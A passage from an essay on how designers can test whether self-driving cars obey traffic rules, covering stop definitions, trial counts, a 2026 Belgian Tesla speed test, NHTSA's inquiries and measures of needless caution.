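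The comparison works better when an assistant acts on the user's behalf. In another OpenAI example reported by Clubic, a user tells ChatGPT to get a 150-dollar airline change fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The rule is clear, the other party is identifiable and the user's gain is a known sum. ChatGPT may not invent a death in the family, and has to admit that it failed and ask whether she wants to pay the fee.

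## Checking that a system follows the rule in use

Even if a designer proves that a learned score ranks every violation last, the car may still roll through stop signs because it misreads them. Test pairs of lawful and unlawful trajectories can't reveal this because they test only the score. The designer also has to check what the car does on the road and, when it breaks a rule, find out why.

### Finding the cause of a violation

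A car that rolls through a stop sign probably does so for one of three reasons, and each needs a different remedy. The car may have missed the sign or put the line in the wrong place, a perception error that better cameras might fix. It may have perceived the junction correctly but copied the rolling stop from human drivers, which better cameras won't change. Or the user may have chosen a setting that allows rolling, and removing that setting won't help if the cause is a perception error.

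To tell these apart, the designer can drive the same car through the same junction many times in each driving profile, keeping the traffic and weather as similar as she can. She needs to record both what the car detected and what it did on each pass.

| What the car detected | When it rolls | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign, or a line in the wrong place | In every profile | Perception error | Better detection or a corrected map |
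| The sign and line, correctly | In every profile | Habit copied from people | Different training data or rewards, and a final check |
| The sign and line, correctly | Only in some profiles | The user's setting | Remove rolling from those profiles |

She would learn very little from one pass per profile. Suppose the car rolls on 8 of 30 passes in its most assertive profile and on none of 30 in its most cautious. If the profile made no difference, a split this uneven would occur in only about 1 in 200 such experiments.

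The causes can also overlap. A faster profile gives the cameras less time to read the sign, so a perception error may appear only in that profile and be mistaken for an effect of the setting. The record would show that the car detected the sign late.

Video of a car can't establish whether its software applied a safety rule. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*, describes dashcam footage of a Tesla that approached a railway crossing at 9 mph while the signals flashed. The car slowed, then tried to cross in front of a train until the driver braked. It may have slowed because the software detected the signals or because the track was bumpy. Similarly, Tesla's filing on the fatal stop-sign crash in New Jersey lists the driver-assistance system as engaged but doesn't explain why the car failed to stop.

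### Defining a full stop

Before counting failures, the designer has to decide what counts as a stop. A workable definition has three parts:

1. the car's speed is at most 0.1 metres per second (0.2 mph);
2. it stays that low for at least half a second without a break;
3. the front bumper is behind the line, and no more than 3 metres behind it.

These numbers are a designer's choices, not a legal standard. Under the 3-metre limit, a car that stops in a queue has to stop again when it reaches the line.

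The speed threshold and the required duration together determine whether a car passes. A car that brakes to a speed *u* and immediately accelerates again, both at 2 metres per second squared, spends *T* − *u* seconds below a threshold of *T* metres per second. If the threshold is 0.5, a car that touches zero for an instant spends exactly half a second below it, which is just enough to pass. If the threshold is 0.1, the same car spends only a tenth of a second below it and would have to stand still for about 0.4 seconds to pass.

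The effect on the pass rate can be large. Suppose a car makes 100 approaches with the same braking and acceleration. It stands still for a second on 70 of them, but on 6 of those it is past the line. On another 10, its speed reaches zero only for an instant. It slows to 0.3 metres per second on 8 and to 1 metre per second on 7, and rolls at 2.5 metres per second on the other 5.

| Definition of a stop | Approaches that pass |
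|---|---|
| Under 3 mph (1.3 m/s) at any moment | 95 |
| At most 0.5 m/s at any moment | 88 |
| At most 0.5 m/s for half a second | 80 |
| At most 0.1 m/s for half a second | 70 |
| The same, with the car behind the line | 64 |

Depending on the threshold, a company could truthfully claim any figure from 64 to 95 percent. The threshold mattered about as much in the counts of human drivers in Pennsylvania. The designer should therefore choose the definition before she sees the data, and publish the lowest speed on every approach so that others can apply their own definitions.

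She should also measure the car's position with something other than its own sensors, such as a roadside camera, because a car that misplaces the line will also misjudge where it stopped.

### How many trials a claim needs

Showing that a car rarely hits anyone takes far more driving than showing that it stops. If the chance of a strike at each stop is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* independent stops without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This falls to 5 percent when *np* is about 3. So if *n* stops pass without a strike, the designer can be 95 percent confident that

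*p* < 3/*n*.

For the break-even figure of 1 in 3 million, this gives the 9 million clean stops mentioned earlier. If there is one strike, she needs about 14 million stops in total.

One test car that approached a stop sign every two minutes, day and night, would take 34 years to reach 9 million stops. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each met 50 stop signs a day would take six months. But most companies update their software more often than that, and the earlier stops count fully only if the update didn't change how the car behaves at junctions. Stops made in dry weather also provide little evidence of how the car behaves in snow.

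The same arithmetic helps in judging companies' published safety claims. Vasquez reports in *Tesla Published Its First European FSD Safety Report* that Teslas using the supervised system had no collisions in 16.6 million kilometres on Dutch highways between April and June 2026. Tesla compared this with 33 collisions in 158.7 million kilometres of manual driving, or one per 4.8 million. The 95 percent upper bound on the system's collision rate is one per 5.5 million kilometres, so its true rate could be only about 13 percent below the manual rate. Zero collisions is still some evidence of an improvement, because the chance of that result at the manual rate is only about 3 percent.

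That comparison also assumes that people used the system on journeys similar to those they drove themselves. Tesla acknowledges that drivers may choose when to engage it based on, for example, the light or the difficulty of the road. Its study of fixed routes in six European cities partly avoids this problem, but covers much less driving.

For most purposes, the designer should measure an event more common than a strike, such as a failure to stop fully. If 300 approaches in a row meet her definition of a full stop, the failure rate is probably below 1 percent, and 3,000 in a row would lower that bound to 0.1 percent. One car can make that many approaches in a few days.

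She can also split the risk of a strike into parts. In the earlier example, someone was about to step into the car's path at one stop in 100, and when the software missed them, a full stop would have prevented half of the strikes that followed. For rolling to add less than 1 strike in 3 million stops, the software would have to miss such a person less than once in 15,000 times. Showing that takes 45,000 encounters without a miss, which is 200 times fewer than 9 million. Engineers can also replay recorded encounters each time the software changes. But the answer depends on the other two numbers, which are also estimates.

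A designer can also count near misses instead of strikes. Cars come within a second of hitting someone much more often than they hit anyone, so a change for the worse shows up sooner. But this assumes that near misses and strikes rise and fall together, which may not be true if a new fault stops the car from detecting people at all.

### The Belgian test of 2026

Outsiders can find frequent violations with much less driving. Over three days in July 2026, Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, tested one new Tesla Model 3 for about 400 kilometres. It published the results on September 24 and summarises them in *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026). Auto.cz's *Letní test FSD v Belgii ukázal problémy s dodržováním rychlostního limitu* describes the method in more detail. The group made 59 passes over 29 stretches of road in the Brussels region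 with a limit of 30 km/h. It also tested residential zones, where the limit is 20 km/h, and cycle streets, where cars may not overtake cyclists.

| Type of road | Places tested | Places where the car exceeded the limit | Average top speed in those places | Places where the screen showed a wrong limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h stretches | 29 | 16 (55%) | 44 km/h | About 90% |
| Residential zones | 12 | 5 (42%) | About 26 km/h | About two-thirds |
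| Cycle streets | 6 | Not given | Not given | All 6 |

According to Auto.cz, the figure of 44 km/h is an average of the highest speeds reached, counting only the stretches where the car broke the limit. Several news reports instead gave it as the car's average speed. Speeding by that much is still serious. Johanna.be, citing the World Health Organization, reports that a pedestrian hit at 44 km/h is nearly six times as likely to die as one hit at 30 km/h.

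With only 29 stretches, the 55 percent figure has a sampling range of about 38 to 72 percent, and the group didn't choose the stretches at random. Repeated passes may also have raised the figure. For example, if the car sped on one pass in three, and each stretch was driven twice and counted if either pass was too fast, 56 percent of stretches would count. The test therefore shows that speeding was common on these roads, but not how common it is across Belgium.

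The test is more useful for diagnosing why the car sped. The car was in its Standard profile, with its speed margin at zero and the function that adapts to surrounding traffic switched off, so the driver hadn't asked it to speed. In many cases the screen briefly showed the 30 km/h sign the car had just read, then switched to 50 km/h as the limit in force, and the car drove to that limit. Autoblog.nl's *Tesla FSD rijdt continu te hard in België* reports that a Citroën C3 read every sign correctly on the same stretches, so the signs were legible.

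The fault therefore seems to lie between reading the sign and deciding which limit applies. The software may have used an outdated map, or discarded the sign's limit after a few seconds and defaulted to 50 km/h. That default would often be wrong in Brussels, where the general limit is 30 km/h, according to Brussels-Capital Region's *Brussels, City 30*. Only Tesla's records could show which explanation is right.

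In November, Tesla cut the maximum speed margin in Europe from 50 percent to 10. This doesn't address this fault, because the margin was already zero. If a car uses a limit of 50 in a 30 zone, it will drive at 50 even with no margin. Lautier reports that the November update contains version 14.2.2.6 of the driving software, the same version number as in the Belgian test. Tesla may have changed how it handles limits elsewhere in the update, but the version number isn't evidence that it did.

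Johanna.be also found that the car was generally cautious and courteous towards pedestrians and cyclists, and often gave way to them. But on the cycle streets it repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists, and the driver had to stop some of the attempts.

Neither Tesla nor the Dutch regulator responded to Reuters' requests for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla’s supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026). A spokesman for the Flemish transport ministry, which approved the system in Belgium, said the driver remains fully responsible. That is a weak answer to a misread speed limit, because a driver who trusts the screen will think 44 km/h is lawful.

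Jalopnik covered the same study in November. Woodard (2026) described the Belgian results on November 10 in *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving*, and Landymore (2026) did so four days later in *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists*. These later articles shouldn't be counted as further evidence.

### What the US regulator asked Tesla

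A regulator can demand the records that outsiders lack. On October 7, 2025, NHTSA opened file PE25012, a preliminary evaluation of traffic violations by Teslas using FSD. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covered about 2.9 million vehicles and listed 58 reports. When NHTSA sent Tesla questions on December 3, it had 80 reports: 62 complaints, 14 crash reports that companies must file, and 4 media reports.

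The letter, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), focuses on red lights, driving on the wrong side of the road, turning from the wrong lane and railway crossings. It doesn't list rolling stops among the violations, though it covers Tesla's stop-sign feature and defines the defect to include responses to signs in general.

In its letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for a timeline of every crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Tesla had to state what the car perceived, whether that was accurate and whether it conflicted with the map. It also had to report the car's planned movement, what the screen showed and what the driver did. With those answers, an investigator could tell a perception error from a bad plan. But NHTSA did not ask which driving profile the car was in, so its questions are less suited to finding violations caused by a user's setting. It also asked when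 the car came to "a complete stop" but did not define the term.

In item 7, NHTSA asked Tesla to list every alert that the system gives when it "takes an action that may violate a traffic safety law". For each alert, Tesla had to say how soon it follows detection, how long it lasts and whether the driver sees or hears it, and supply a picture if it is visual. Any such alert would show that the software can detect at least some of its own violations, and NHTSA could then ask why it doesn't prevent them. If there are no alerts, drivers have to notice every violation unaided.

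In the letter, the regulator also asks how many miles cars have driven with FSD engaged. Without that number, it can't turn the 80 reports into a rate. Even with it, the rate would be a minimum, because most drivers probably don't write to the regulator when their car runs a red light without hitting anything.

Tesla's answers were due on January 19, 2026. That month Tesla said it still had 8,313 records to check by hand, at about 300 a day, because keyword searches returned many unrelated to violations (Asianet Newsable (2026)). This suggests that Tesla had no reliable automatic label for a traffic violation. A designer who runs her rule tests on every drive and stores the results could find the violations in an afternoon.

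NHTSA then gave Tesla until March 9 to hand over crash data such as video, as Electrek (2026) reported, and until April 13 to describe its software changes. NHTSA granted another partial extension on March 20, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). The investigation still appears to be a preliminary evaluation. UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* (2026) mentioned it in October but reported neither an upgrade nor a closure.

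A separate FSD investigation, into poor visibility, did move up to an engineering analysis in 2026. NHTSA believed that limits in Tesla's data and labelling could have led the company to report too few crashes, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. So a company may undercount incidents even when it answers a regulator's questions in full.

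### Driverless Teslas in school zones

On October 9, 2026, NHTSA opened file DP26010 to consider a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimates that about 1,000 cars are affected and lists four incidents and no crashes. The evidence is thin, because three of the four incidents are social media videos that came with the petition and the fourth may be the petition itself.

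NHTSA has not yet opened an investigation. It has 120 days from receiving a petition to grant or deny it, so its decision is due by about January 21, 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). If it grants the petition, it will open a formal investigation.

No driver sits in these cars to choose a speed margin, so a user's setting is an unlikely cause. Misreading the limit is more plausible, because a school-zone limit often applies only at certain times. In a 100-day Australian trial of a supervised Tesla, University of Queensland (2026) reported trouble with time-restricted limits, including those in school zones. Australian signs differ from American ones, and the software may too, so the trial only suggests a cause to check. An investigator could drive the same street during school hours, in the evening and on a holiday. A car that keeps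 to the lower limit all three times is also misreading the sign, but that error is much less dangerous than exceeding the limit during school hours.

### Measuring too much caution

Any test that counts only violations will favour the most timid software, so the designer has to measure needless caution on the same drives.

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Needless stops | Stops per 100 km that neither a rule nor another road user required, judged from video |
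| Extra waiting | Seconds between the way becoming clear and the car moving off |
| Blocked traffic | Seconds of needless waiting multiplied by the number of vehicles held up |
| Corrections by the user | Presses of the accelerator per 100 full stops |
| False alerts | Warnings per hour with nothing to warn about |

If a car stops properly but then waits 12 seconds too long with five vehicles behind it, those vehicles lose a minute in total, as much time as 20 rolling stops would save at three seconds each. The delay to a blocked fire engine needs to be counted separately, because adding it to everyone else's would hide it.

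If the driver presses the accelerator after a full stop, when the junction is clear, the car was probably too slow to set off. If she presses it before the car has stopped, she may want to roll through without stopping. A designer who treats both presses the same could weaken the rule while trying to shorten the wait.

Published evidence on needless stops is mostly anecdotal. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Full Self Driving (FSD)* (2022) lists stop signs among the places where the software was too timid, based on one owner's 2,000 miles of driving with it in six weeks. That software is long out of date, and what an owner considers too timid is partly a matter of taste.

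Auto Express tested false alerts more systematically when it compared the driver-assistance systems of seven cars, scoring each out of 41, according to BMWBlog's *The BMW iX3 Beat Tesla And Volvo In A Seven-Car Driver Assistance* (2026). The BMW scored 39, read every speed limit correctly and never beeped without a reason. The Leapmotor B10 scored 8, and its systems were so bad that the testers switched them off. The Jaecoo 7 gave phantom warnings about lanes and distraction, and showed conflicting speed limits on its two displays. The BMW's result suggests that a car can follow the limit closely without needless alerts, though one magazine's scores can't show how many owners will leave the systems on.

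Caution and compliance also need separate scores. The Tesla in Brussels readily gave way to pedestrians but drove too fast on more than half of the 30 km/h stretches. On a single scale from timid to aggressive, those two results could average out and make the car seem to drive normally.
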